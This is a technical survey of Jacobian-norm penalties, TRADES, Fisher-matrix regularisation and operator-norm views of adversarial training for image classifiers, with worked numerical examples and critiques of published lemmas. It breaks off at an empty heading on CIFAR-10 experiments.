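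Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, added a Frobenius penalty on the logit Jacobian in a second phase, after ordinary training. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained from the start with a penalty on F², the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. For a linear model, F² is the sum of the squared weights, so the penalty is ordinary weight decay. The penalty does not depend on the label, so it is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, and a network could also train with it on unlabelled inputs.

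The case for the penalty rests on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. To first order, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary between the predicted class and another class is

(difference between the two logits) / ‖difference between their Jacobian rows‖₂

The denominator is at most √2·F, so Jakubovitz and Giryes replace it with √2·F to get a lower bound on the distance. In the example, the logit of class 1 exceeds the others by log 18 ≈ 2.89, and the difference between the rows has length √5. The distance is about 1.29, and the lower bound is 0.83. Cross-entropy increases the numerator, while the penalty reduces F. Rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the distance unchanged, so the penalty helps only if it changes the logits by more than a rescaling.

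Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the average Frobenius norm of MNIST networks at clean images and at images altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary:

| Training | F at clean images | F at attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 |

Adversarial training did not change the Jacobian norm at clean images but lowered it by about a quarter at attacked ones. This result comes from only one architecture on an easy dataset, but it fits the identity, because adversarial training acts on the loss, which can be insensitive to an input change even where the logits change sharply.

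Other kinds of regularisation can also shrink the Jacobian. In the MNIST experiments of Hoffman and colleagues, the average F was 32.9 without regularisation, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty, at nearly the same clean accuracy. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, weight decay reduced F from 115 to 29. The Jacobian penalty reduced it to 4 but lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised F to 184 and gave the best clean accuracy of any method used on its own.

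Sokolić and colleagues had earlier penalised the Jacobian of the probabilities instead of the logits. The softmax multiplies J by the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the same standard derivative. In the three-class example, this reduces the Frobenius norm from 2.45 to 0.23, whichever class is correct. A penalty on the probabilities therefore becomes small at every confident prediction, including the wrong ones, on which double backpropagation is strongest. Varga and colleagues compared the two Jacobians and preferred that of the logits, partly because the softmax can make the penalty's gradients with respect to the weights very small. In their tests of clean accuracy, double backpropagation did best on MNIST, and a randomised form of the logit penalty did best on CIFAR-10 with a reduced training set.

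### Shifts that change no prediction

Adding the same function h(x) to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the loss, because the common factor exp(h(x)) cancels. It does add the gradient of h to every row of the logit Jacobian, so the Jacobian's Frobenius norm can grow without limit while the classifier's predictions stay the same.

Such a shift doesn't change the gradient penalty. The entries of p − e sum to zero, so a vector added to every row of J cancels in Jᵀ(p − e). *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) presents a Jacobian penalty with the same property. This cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average squared ℓ2 distance between the rows for two classes, taken over all K² ordered pairs of classes. In the example, the squared distances between different rows are 5, 5 and 4. Each counts twice,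 and a row's distance to itself is zero, so the penalty is 2(5 + 5 + 4)/9 = 28/9 ≈ 3.11.

They chose differences because differences between logits decide the class. They proved that a perturbation cannot change the prediction if its size is below

(difference between the two logits) / (largest dual norm of the difference between their rows, anywhere in a surrounding ball)

for every competing class, as long as the perturbation stays inside that ball. For a linear classifier, the guarantee is exact. For other networks, it needs the slopes throughout the ball, while the penalty measures them only at the training inputs. Bounding the slope locally was still worth the effort. On networks with one hidden layer, it gave guarantees up to about eight times as large as a single bound for the whole input space.

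Here is what each penalty charges in the example, before and after adding 10 times the first input coordinate to every logit:

| Penalty | What it charges for | Class 1 correct | Class 2 correct | Class 1 correct, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | squared norm of g | 0.04 | 4.24 | 0.04 |
| Frobenius, logits | squares of all entries of J | 6 | 6 | 346 |
| Frobenius, probabilities | the same, after the softmax | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
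| Cross-Lipschitz | squared differences between rows | 3.11 | 3.11 | 3.11 |

Other variants weight the rows of the Jacobian differently. Helland and VanHoudnos weight them by the Fisher matrix, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) derives a penalty with two parts. The first penalizes logit changes most when the loss is sensitive to them, and the second penalizes changes in all logits equally.

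A simple formula connects the Frobenius and cross-Lipschitz penalties. The average of the squared row norms equals the squared norm of the average row plus the average squared deviation from it, so

F²/K = ‖average row‖₂² + ½ · (cross-Lipschitz penalty)

In the example, this is 2 = 0.44 + 1.56. A shift can change only the average row. Most classifiers have a linear last layer, so subtracting the average of its weight rows from each row centres the logits and removes the average row without changing any prediction. If a network minimises the clean loss plus a multiple of F², its average row must be zero at every training input, because centring would otherwise lower the objective. The two penalties are then proportional, and with matched weights they have the same minimisers.

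Jakubovitz and Giryes reported better results with the Frobenius penalty than with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, but the gap probably reflects the training procedure or the penalty weights more than what the penalties measure. They also argued that the Frobenius penalty takes less computation, because it needs the norms of K gradients while the cross-Lipschitz penalty needs K(K − 1)/2 differences, or 4,950 for 100 classes. By the formula above, however, both penalties can be computed from the K gradients and their average.

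### Estimating the norm with random projections

Computing the exact Jacobian is impractical for large problems because backpropagation computes the gradient of only one output at a time. It takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet. Gu and Rigazio proposed penalising the full Jacobian in 2014 but, as Hoffman and colleagues recount, decided that it required too much computation and penalised the Jacobian of each layer separately.

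A layer-wise penalty restricts the network more because it also penalises changes that later layers would discard. It may still be useful for other purposes. *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) compared a layer-wise penalty with an input-gradient penalty as part of a study of 960 small training runs. Average accuracy was 76.70% with the layer-wise penalty and 76.36% with the gradient penalty. Some of the datasets had corrupted labels or noisy inputs, but the study did not test adversarial perturbations.

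Random projections avoid the problem by estimating F² without forming the matrix. Let v be a vector of K independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then Jᵀv is the gradient of the single number v·z, the sum of the logits with random signs, so one backward pass computes it. Its squared length is

‖Jᵀv‖₂² = Σᵢ ‖rowᵢ‖₂² + Σ vᵢvⱼ·(rowᵢ·rowⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

The products vᵢvⱼ with i ≠ j average to zero, which leaves F². In the example, Jᵀv = (2v₁, v₂ − v₃). Its squared length is 4 when v₂ and v₃ agree and 8 when they differ, so the average is 6, which equals F².

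Training with the estimate works as follows:

1. Compute the logits of each input in the batch and draw a fresh v for each.
2. Backpropagate v·z to the input to get Jᵀv.
3. Average the squared lengths over the batch, multiply by the penalty weight and add the result to the clean loss.
4. Backpropagate the total to the weights.

Step 4 must differentiate through step 2. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep, formed by joining the forward and backward passes. The estimator needs about as much computation as double backpropagation, but it combines the logits using random signs instead of the weights p − e.

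Any distribution works if the entries of v are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. Varga and colleagues drew v from a normal distribution. Hoffman and colleagues drew it from the unit sphere and multiplied the squared length by K, a factor missing from one of their printed formulas but present in their algorithm. The choice affects the variance of the estimate, which in the example is 4 with random signs, 9.6 with the sphere and 40 with normal entries. Normal entries give a noisier estimate than signs because their squares vary, so even the terms that should add up to F² fluctuate.

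A single projection gives a rough estimate of the penalty for one input, but training averages these estimates over a batch. Hoffman and colleagues proved that, for any network, the estimate's variance is less than twice the square of F² when directions are drawn from the sphere. With batches of 100 on MNIST, one projection gave nearly the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training, and about twice as long for a larger network on CIFAR-10. With several projections per input, averaging the projected gradients before squaring, instead of after, divides the expected penalty by the number of projections.

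Subtracting the mean of v from each of its entries removes J's average row, so the same method then estimates K/2 times the cross-Lipschitz penalty. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also describes projecting from the input side, where a forward pass computes Ju for a random input direction u. The squared length of Ju again averages to F². *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) estimates other matrix norms without forming J, including the norm of its longest row.

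### Pooled outputs

A penalty can miss large slopes entirely if it combines the outputs before differentiating. Li, You and Huang (2026) ran into this problem in *ROAD* when training an image generator. The generator learns by trying to fool a critic, a second network that judges whether images are real. Their critic produces many logits, for different positions in the image and different depths of a pretrained network, and each logit has its own logistic loss. The usual method averages the logits and penalizes the squared gradient of the average at real images.

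Suppose a critic has one input x and two logits, 5x and −5x. Their average is zero everywhere, so the pooled penalty is also zero, even though the logits have slopes of 5 and −5. The average loss can still have a nonzero slope, because its logistic terms weight the two slopes differently unless the logits are equal. At x = 0.4, for example, the average loss on a real image has a slope of about 1.9.

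Li and colleagues proved that F² divided by the number of logits is at least the squared gradient of this loss, while no multiple of the pooled penalty gives such a bound. They replaced the pooled penalty with an estimate of F² from one random sign vector, which takes the same amount of computation. The generator's FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images, improved from 12.08 to 11.03. The new penalty beat the pooled version at every weight they tried. These results concern image quality, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness.

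Pooling would be an even worse choice for a softmax classifier. Adding the same amount to every logit changes their average but not the predictions, so a pooled penalty would apply only to slopes that do not affect predictions. In ROAD's critic, such a shift does change the loss, and a cross-Lipschitz penalty would not penalize it.

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) seems to show the opposite, since penalising the gradient of the summed class outputs worked better than penalising that of the output vector. But that network scores each class by a kernel distance, without a softmax, and its penalty pushes the squared gradient norm towards 1 instead of 0. The penalty is meant to keep the network sensitive to its input so that it does not map different inputs to the same features.

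## TRADES and the penalty on changes in predicted probabilities

Penalties on the logit Jacobian can penalize logit changes that don't affect the network's predictions. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, works with the predicted probabilities directly. Its loss is the clean loss plus the largest change in these probabilities that any perturbation in the ball can cause. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, whose name abbreviates "tradeoff-inspired adversarial defense via surrogate-loss minimization".

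### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues started by counting mistakes. The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The robust error is the share for which at least one point in the perturbation ball gets the wrong label. Every input in the second group is either wrong already or right but within ε of the decision boundary. Calling the share of the latter the boundary error gives

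robust error = natural error + boundary error

Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. Suppose the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between intervals of length ε. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

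This split is exact at any radius and needs no derivatives, unlike the Taylor split into a clean loss and a gradient penalty. However, it cannot be used directly for training, because the number of mistakes does not change under most small changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore bounded each part by a differentiable loss. For two classes and a score f whose sign decides the class, an ordinary loss on y·f(x) replaces the natural error. The same kind of loss on f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ, maximised over the ball, replaces the boundary error, since the product is negative when x and x + δ fall on opposite sides of the boundary. They proved that the resulting bound on robust error holds for any data distribution and is essentially tight for some.

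The proof covers two classes. For more, they carried the idea over as a heuristic, and the version in common use is

minimise over θ: E [ L(x) + β · max { KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and the KL divergence from p to p′ is Σ p(k)·log(p(k)/p′(k)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The weight β is 1/λ. The paper's formula has a cross-entropy between the two predictions in place of the KL divergence, but Helland and VanHoudnos point out that the released code uses the KL divergence. These two penalties differ by the entropy of p(x), which does not depend on δ, so the same perturbation maximises both.

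Raising β buys robustness with clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, a ResNet-18 had these accuracies under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Helland and VanHoudnos trained a network with β = 10,000, and it labelled every image a ship, the many-class equivalent of always answering "positive". With β = 6 and a larger network, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. *SORA* (2026) still uses β = 6 for its TRADES baseline. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that TRADES sometimes produces gradient masking, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Robust accuracy therefore needs to be measured with strong attacks.

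### Why the leading term is quadratic

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack pushes the prediction away from a fixed label, and a small perturbation δ usually changes the loss to first order. TRADES instead measures the distance from the network's own prediction on the clean input. That distance is zero at δ = 0 and cannot be negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the slope there is zero.

The expansion shows what remains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, give the steps:

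1. The first-order term is −δ·Σ p(k)∇log p(k). Since p(k)∇log p(k) = ∇p(k), the sum is the gradient of Σ p(k), which is always 1. The term vanishes.
2. The second-order term is −½·δᵀ[Σ p(k)∇²log p(k)]δ. The second derivative of log p(k) is ∇²p(k)/p(k) minus the product of ∇log p(k) with its own transpose.
3. Weighted by p(k), the ∇²p(k)/p(k) parts add up to the second derivative of 1, which is zero again. Only the products survive.

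The result is

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½·δᵀFδ, with F = Σ p(k)·∇log p(k)∇log p(k)ᵀ

F is the Fisher matrix (from here on, F no longer stands for the Frobenius norm). *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) notes that F is exactly the Hessian of the KL divergence at δ = 0. But F contains only first derivatives of the network, so two networks with the same probabilities and logit slopes at x have the same F, even if the logits curve sharply in one and are linear in the other.

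The vector −∇log p(k) would be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input if class k were correct. So δᵀFδ is the squared first-order change in the loss, averaged over labels drawn from the network's predictions, whereas a gradient penalty uses only the true label.

### The Fisher matrix and the Jacobian

In terms of logits, ∇log p(k) is row k of the Jacobian J minus the average row, weighted by the probabilities. F is therefore the covariance matrix of the rows:

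F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The three-class example has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The average row is (1.8, 0), and the deviations from it are (0.2, 0), (−1.8, 1) and (−1.8, −1). Weighting their squares by the probabilities and summing gives 0.9·0.04 + 0.1·3.24 = 0.36 for the first coordinate and 0.1·1 = 0.10 for the second. The cross terms cancel, so F is diagonal with entries 0.36 and 0.10.

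Because F is a covariance, its trace can also be computed from differences between pairs of rows. It is the sum of p(i)·p(j)·‖row i − row j‖₂² over all pairs of classes i < j, or 0.045·5 + 0.045·5 + 0.0025·4 = 0.46 here. This is the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko with each pair weighted by the product of its two probabilities. When all classes are equally likely, it equals half that penalty.

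To turn F into a matrix norm, let A be the matrix whose row k is √p(k)·∇log p(k), or equally ∇p(k)/√p(k). Then F = AᵀA, and δᵀFδ is the squared ℓ2 length of Aδ. Its largest value over an ℓp ball of radius ε is ε² times the square of the p-to-2 operator norm of A, the largest ℓ2 output for an input of ℓp size one. To second order, TRADES thus minimises

L(x) + (βε²/2)·‖A‖²ₚ→₂

Helland and VanHoudnos derived this form, and they describe it as regularising the whole Jacobian instead of the gradient for a single label.

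In the example with ε = 0.1, the worst ℓ2 perturbation lies along the first coordinate, and the penalty before multiplying by β is ½·0.01·0.36 = 0.0018. Under ℓ∞ both coordinates can move by the full 0.1, which gives ½·0.01·0.46 = 0.0023. The first-order gradient penalty with class 1 correct is 0.02 under either norm. Halving the radius widens the gap:

| Radius | Gradient penalty | KL penalty, ℓ2 | KL penalty, ℓ∞ |
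|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0018 | 0.0023 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00045 | 0.000575 |

Halving the radius halves the gradient penalty and cuts the KL penalty to a quarter. To match the gradient penalty under ℓ2, β must be about 11 at the larger radius and 22 at the smaller one. A β tuned at one radius therefore gives the KL penalty a different strength, relative to the gradient penalty, at another radius.

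The KL penalty also ignores the label. If class 2 were correct, the ℓ2 gradient penalty at ε = 0.1 would jump to 0.206, while the KL penalty would stay at 0.0018. With two classes and a logit margin m, the quadratic form is

(ε²/2)·p(y)·(1 − p(y))·‖∇m‖\*²

so, like a Frobenius penalty on the probabilities, it fades at every confident prediction. Correcting the wrong ones is left to the clean loss.

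This fading brings back the rescaling problem, but only in the Taylor approximation. Consider the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, −4), an example with margin 2, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Multiplying the weights and bias by five reduces the quadratic penalty from 0.41 to 0.004. The largest KL divergence in the ball, which TRADES penalizes, rises from 0.71 to 4.02 because the attack still crosses the boundary and now overturns a near-certain prediction.

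Zhang, Li and colleagues bound the expansion's error by a constant times ‖δ‖³ and measured it on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. It ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0017. They call this negligible because it is less than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue of F. But the error should be compared with ½·δᵀFδ, which also depends on the size and direction of δ and can be far smaller than that eigenvalue.

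### The random start and virtual adversarial training

A PGD attack on the KL divergence never moves if it starts from the clean input, because the gradient at δ = 0 is zero and so is its sign. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001 to every coordinate before the first step.

At a small random displacement d, the gradient of the KL divergence is approximately Fd. Multiplying by F stretches d most along the directions in which the probabilities are most sensitive. In the example, if d = (0.6, 0.8), then Fd = (0.216, 0.08), which points along (0.94, 0.35). The value of δᵀFδ for a unit step rises from 0.19 to 0.33, close to the maximum of 0.36. Repeating the multiplication, a procedure called power iteration, would bring the direction to the top eigenvector.

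Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, had already built a training method on this. Their work continues *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), and its aim was better accuracy with few labels. The "virtual" label is the network's own prediction, so the method can use unlabelled inputs. For each input it does the following:

1. Draw a random unit vector d.
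2. Compute the gradient of the KL divergence at the displacement ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶.
3. Rescale that gradient to ℓ2 length ε and use it as the perturbation.
4. Add the KL divergence at the perturbed input, times a weight α, to the loss.

For small ε, Miyato and colleagues' penalty is (αε²/2) times the largest eigenvalue of F. This is the TRADES penalty for an ℓ2 ball, with α in place of β. They concluded that tuning either α or ε is enough when ε is small. Their weight update treats the clean prediction as a constant, whereas TRADES differentiates through both the clean and perturbed predictions.

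One gradient was enough in the virtual adversarial training experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one power iteration and 14.25% with four. The rank of F helps to explain this. The probability-weighted deviations of the rows add up to zero, so with ten classes F has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues out of 3,072, and multiplying by F once removes every other direction. Random noise lies mostly in those other directions. Averaged over random perturbations of fixed ℓ2 length, the KL penalty is at most 9/3072, or 0.3%, of its worst-case value. On a smaller network, the test error was 18.56% with random directions and no power iteration, against 14.87% with virtual adversarial training.

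Other defences use F directly. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) penalises the largest eigenvalue of F. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the top eigenvector from the small matrix AAᵀ, which has one row per class. They move each coordinate by ε in the direction of the eigenvector's sign, then train with cross-entropy on the true labels.

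The eigenvector does not determine the sign of the perturbation, because δ and −δ give the same δᵀFδ, and the published algorithm has no step for choosing between them. In the three-class example with class 1 correct, a step of −0.1 along the first coordinate raises the loss, but a step of +0.1 lowers it. Some of the "adversarial" examples may therefore be easier to classify than the originals.

### The Frobenius bound

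The p-to-2 norm takes a lot of computation under ℓ∞, so Helland and VanHoudnos replaced it with the Frobenius norm of A. They claim in Lemma 3.1 that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the p-to-2 norm for every p of 2 or more, but of these values, this holds only for p = 2.

A model with two inputs and logits 2(x₁ + x₂) and −2(x₁ + x₂) gives a counterexample to the lemma. At a point where x₁ + x₂ = 0, the classes are equally likely, and the gradients of their probabilities are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Dividing these gradients by √0.5 gives the rows of A, whose squared entries add up to 8, so the Frobenius norm is 2.83. Multiplying A by the ℓ∞ perturbation (1, 1) gives a vector of length 4, which exceeds that norm. Rescaled to unit ℓp norm, the same perturbation violates the lemma for every p above 2.

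The proof in their appendix bounds only the largest eigenvalue of F, which is the case p = 2. It also shows that the p-to-2 norm never shrinks as p grows, so an upper bound at p = 2 cannot simply carry over to larger p. The missing factor comes from comparing norms of δ. With n input coordinates, ‖δ‖₂ is at most n^(1/2 − 1/p)·‖δ‖ₚ, so

‖A‖ₚ→₂ ≤ n^(1/2 − 1/p) · (Frobenius norm of A)

At p = ∞ the factor is √n, which the counterexample attains, since √2·2.83 ≈ 4. For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072 and √n is about 55. Because the penalty squares the norm, the Frobenius version can be too small by a factor of up to 3,072.

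At p = ∞ the lemma's inequality is reversed. Over random choices of signs for the coordinates of δ, the average squared length of Aδ is the squared Frobenius norm, and the maximum is at least the average. The two norms are equal only if F is diagonal, as in the three-class example, where both squares are 0.46. Helland and VanHoudnos therefore used a lower bound on the quadratic form of TRADES as if it were an upper bound in their ℓ∞ experiment.

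They also present the Frobenius norm of A as an upper bound on the Jacobian penalties of Hoffman and colleagues and of Jakubovitz and Giryes, but those penalties use the Jacobian of the logits, which the norm of A does not bound. In the example, the norm of A is 0.68 and that of the logit Jacobian is 2.45. The norm of A does bound that of the Jacobian of the probabilities, because dividing a row by √p(k) never shortens it.

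### What the penalty says about Lipschitz constants

Helland and VanHoudnos's Proposition 3.1 states that, for a network with K classes, if the p-to-2 norm of A is at most L/√K throughout some region, then the probabilities and logits both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L there, measured in ℓ2.

For the probabilities, the conclusion holds on any ball and can be strengthened. Multiplying row k of A by √p(k) gives the gradient of p(k), and this multiplication cannot lengthen any output of A, which removes the factor √K from their argument. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the spectral norm of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most ½. Because the outputs of A are always perpendicular to the vector with entries √p(k), this bound implies that the multiplication shrinks them by at least a factor of √2. The Lipschitz constant of the probabilities is therefore at most L/√(2K), or 0.22·L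 with ten classes.

The conclusion fails for the logits, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can make them arbitrarily steep without changing A. The proof relies on softmax having a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which limits how fast the probabilities change as the logits change. Nair improves that constant to ½, but this still only bounds changes in the probabilities by changes in the logits, and no constant gives the reverse bound.

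The implication from logits to probabilities is sound. Zhang, Li and colleagues show in an appendix that the largest eigenvalue of F is at most 2·max p(k)(1 − p(k)) times the squared spectral norm of J. In the three-class example the bound is 0.72 and the true value 0.36. (Their main text omits the 2, and without it the bound fails for two equally likely classes with opposite rows.)

Going from F back to the logits, only differences between logits can be bounded, and the bound depends on the probabilities:

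‖∇(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖₂ ≤ √(1/p(i) + 1/p(j)) · ‖A‖₂→₂

For classes 1 and 2 of the example, the left side is 2.24 and the right side is 2.76. When there are two classes, the two sides are equal. The factor is then 2 if both classes are equally likely and about 32 if the network is 99.9% confident, so for the same penalty value, the logit margin can be about 16 times as steep at the confident input.

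## Multi-step attacks and the operator norm of the Jacobian

Virtual adversarial training finds its perturbation by power iteration on the Fisher matrix. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann showed in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) that PGD applies a very similar procedure to the Jacobian of the logits, J. They proved that, under certain conditions, training against a PGD attack is the same as penalising an operator norm of J at each training input.

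### The power method and PGD side by side

The power method finds the spectral norm of J, and the input direction that attains it, without forming the matrix:

1. Start with a random unit vector v in input space.
2. Compute Jv, the first-order change in the logits when the input moves along v. Rescale it to length one and call it u.
3. Compute Jᵀu and rescale it to length one. This is the new v. Return to step 2.

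Step 2 carries an input change forward through the network, and step 3 carries a logit change back by ordinary backpropagation. Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, which stretches it most along the dominant singular vector, the direction in which the logits change fastest. In the three-class example, with Jacobian rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), JᵀJ multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 2:

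| Round | v | Length of Jv |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.65 |
| 1 | (0.83, 0.55) | 1.84 |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.32) | 1.95 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.16) | 1.99 |

The spectral norm is 2, which v = (1, 0) attains.

As *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) recounts, Boyd extended the method in 1974 to the p-to-q operator norm, which is the largest ℓq size of the output for an input of ℓp size one. The extension changes only the rescaling, so that u becomes the gradient of the ℓq norm at Jv, and v becomes the vector of ℓp size one that maximises v·Jᵀu. For p = ∞, this v is the vector of signs that FGSM uses. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) applied this version to the Jacobians of hidden layers to build a single perturbation that works on many images.

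Now take a PGD attack that maximises the ℓq norm of the change in the logits, ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖q, within an ℓp ball:

| Operation | Power method | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Jv | z(x + δ) − z(x) |
| Output direction u | gradient of the ℓq norm at Jv | gradient of the ℓq norm at z(x + δ) − z(x) |
| Backward pass | Jᵀu, with J taken at x | Jᵀu, with J taken at x + δ |
| Input direction v | ℓp unit vector that maximises v·Jᵀu | the same |
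| Update | replace the old v | add αv to δ and project onto the ball |

If the network is linear throughout the ball, the forward and backward passes agree up to a factor of ε. If the step size α is also very large, the previous δ is negligible next to αv and the projection gives εv, so the updates agree too.

### The theorem and its conditions

Theorem 1 of Roth and colleagues covers ReLU networks and p and q in {1, 2, ∞}. It assumes that the ball lies inside one linear region of the network, that the step size goes to infinity, and that the loss in the inner problem is the ℓq norm of the change in the logits. PGD and the power method then take identical steps, and the two training objectives coincide:

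L(x) + λ·max ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖q = L(x) + λε·‖J‖p→q

The formula follows from the definition of the operator norm. Inside a linear region the logits change by exactly Jδ, and the largest ℓq norm of Jδ over the ball is ε times the operator norm. This holds for any p and q of at least 1 and involves no step size, so the remaining conditions matter only for the claim about identical steps. The left side of the formula is closer to TRADES than to Mądry and colleagues' objective because it adds the change in the outputs to the clean loss.

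In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of Roth and colleagues' paper, one reviewer doubted that a ball of radius 8/255 would fit inside a single linear region, and another doubted that it would do so throughout training. Roth and colleagues replied in effect that the Jacobian only needs to stay roughly constant. They measured how far the last hidden layer departs from its linear approximation as a perturbation grows. After adversarial training or training with their penalty, but not after ordinary training, the layer stayed close to linear up to the training radius, even in adversarial directions. Both methods also made more ReLU units keep their on-or-off state when an image changed slightly, but had no such effect around random points far from the data.

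This is good evidence for networks at the end of training. It doesn't settle what happens at the beginning, because the penalised networks started from an ordinarily trained checkpoint, where the approximation is poor. Even in the robust networks, adversarial perturbations aligned less with the dominant singular vector as they grew larger. Roth and colleagues call extending the theorem to balls that cross regions "highly nontrivial".

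The condition that steps be unbounded makes little practical difference. The experiments used ten steps of just 0.2ε each, but when Roth and colleagues varied the step size in adversarial training, robustness rose at first and then levelled off, with no significant change even at very large step sizes.

For a cross-entropy loss on the logits, the output direction u is p − e, the predicted probabilities minus the label vector. The label fixes much of u, and Jv affects it only by changing the probabilities. The attack can therefore have no component along the dominant singular vector. For example, suppose the Jacobian rows for two classes are (10, 1) and (10, −1). The spectral norm is about 14.1, attained along the first input coordinate, which moves both logits equally and changes no prediction. A cross-entropy attack moves only along the second coordinate, where a unit step changes the logits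 by about 1.4 in Euclidean norm.

As one reviewer objected, adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy or the KL divergence. Roth and colleagues also used cross-entropy for adversarial training, so their experiments test a broader claim than the one they proved.

### Which operator norms are computable

Here are the nine operator norms for p and q in {1, 2, ∞}, with their values in the three-class example. Rows of J belong to classes and columns to input coordinates:

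| | ℓ1 output | ℓ2 output | ℓ∞ output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 input | largest ℓ1 norm of a column: 2 | largest ℓ2 norm of a column: 2 | largest absolute entry: 2 |
| ℓ2 input | NP-hard: 2.83 | largest singular value: 2 | largest ℓ2 norm of a row: 2 |
| ℓ∞ input | NP-hard: 4 | NP-hard: 2.45 | largest ℓ1 norm of a row: 2 |

If a matrix norm is NP-hard to compute, no algorithm can compute it for every matrix in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009) explains that for ℓ∞ inputs with n coordinates, the maximum always lies at one of the ball's 2ⁿ corners, so a suitable matrix can encode a hard search over sign patterns.

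A classifier's Jacobian has few rows, however, which makes two of the three hard entries manageable. The p-to-q norm of J equals the norm of Jᵀ from the dual of ℓq to the dual of ℓp, so the search can run over output vectors instead of input vectors. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (Objois and Vladu, 2025) also uses this duality. *A top nine list* (Lewis, 2023) proves that the 2-to-1 norm is the largest ‖Jᵀu‖₂ over all sign vectors u with one entry per class. Ten classes give 1,024 such vectors, and only half need checking because u and −u give the same value. Replacing ‖Jᵀu‖₂ with ‖Jᵀu‖₁ gives the ∞-to-1 norm. Neither search is feasible with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For the ∞-to-2 norm, u ranges over a whole sphere, so there is no short list of vectors to check even with ten classes.

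The power method can be run for any of these norms, but it may stop at the wrong value. Objois and Vladu cite a convergence guarantee for matrices without negative entries when p is at least q, whereas Jacobians have entries of both signs. When p is smaller than q, the method can fail even on a matrix without negative entries. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* gives the example of a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose 2-to-∞ norm is 2. The method keeps only the largest output in each round, so from a random start it has a 0.295 probability of picking the second output, staying there, and returning 1. The paper calls this divergence, although the method converges immediately to the wrong value. PGD would make the same mistake under the conditions of the theorem, which make it equivalent to the power method.

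The paper's alternative, TwINEst, estimates the length of every row of a matrix A from random signs. For a random sign vector s, multiplying each entry of s by the matching entry of AAᵀs gives, on average, the squared row lengths. TwINEst averages several such estimates, picks the row with the largest result, and computes its length exactly. Its samples can run in parallel, while the power method's rounds must run in sequence. TwINEst needs many samples when the two longest rows are close in length. The paper's bound on how many samples are sufficient grows with the inverse square of the gap between their squared lengths. A refined version reduces this to the inverse of the gap.

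### The CIFAR-10 experiments

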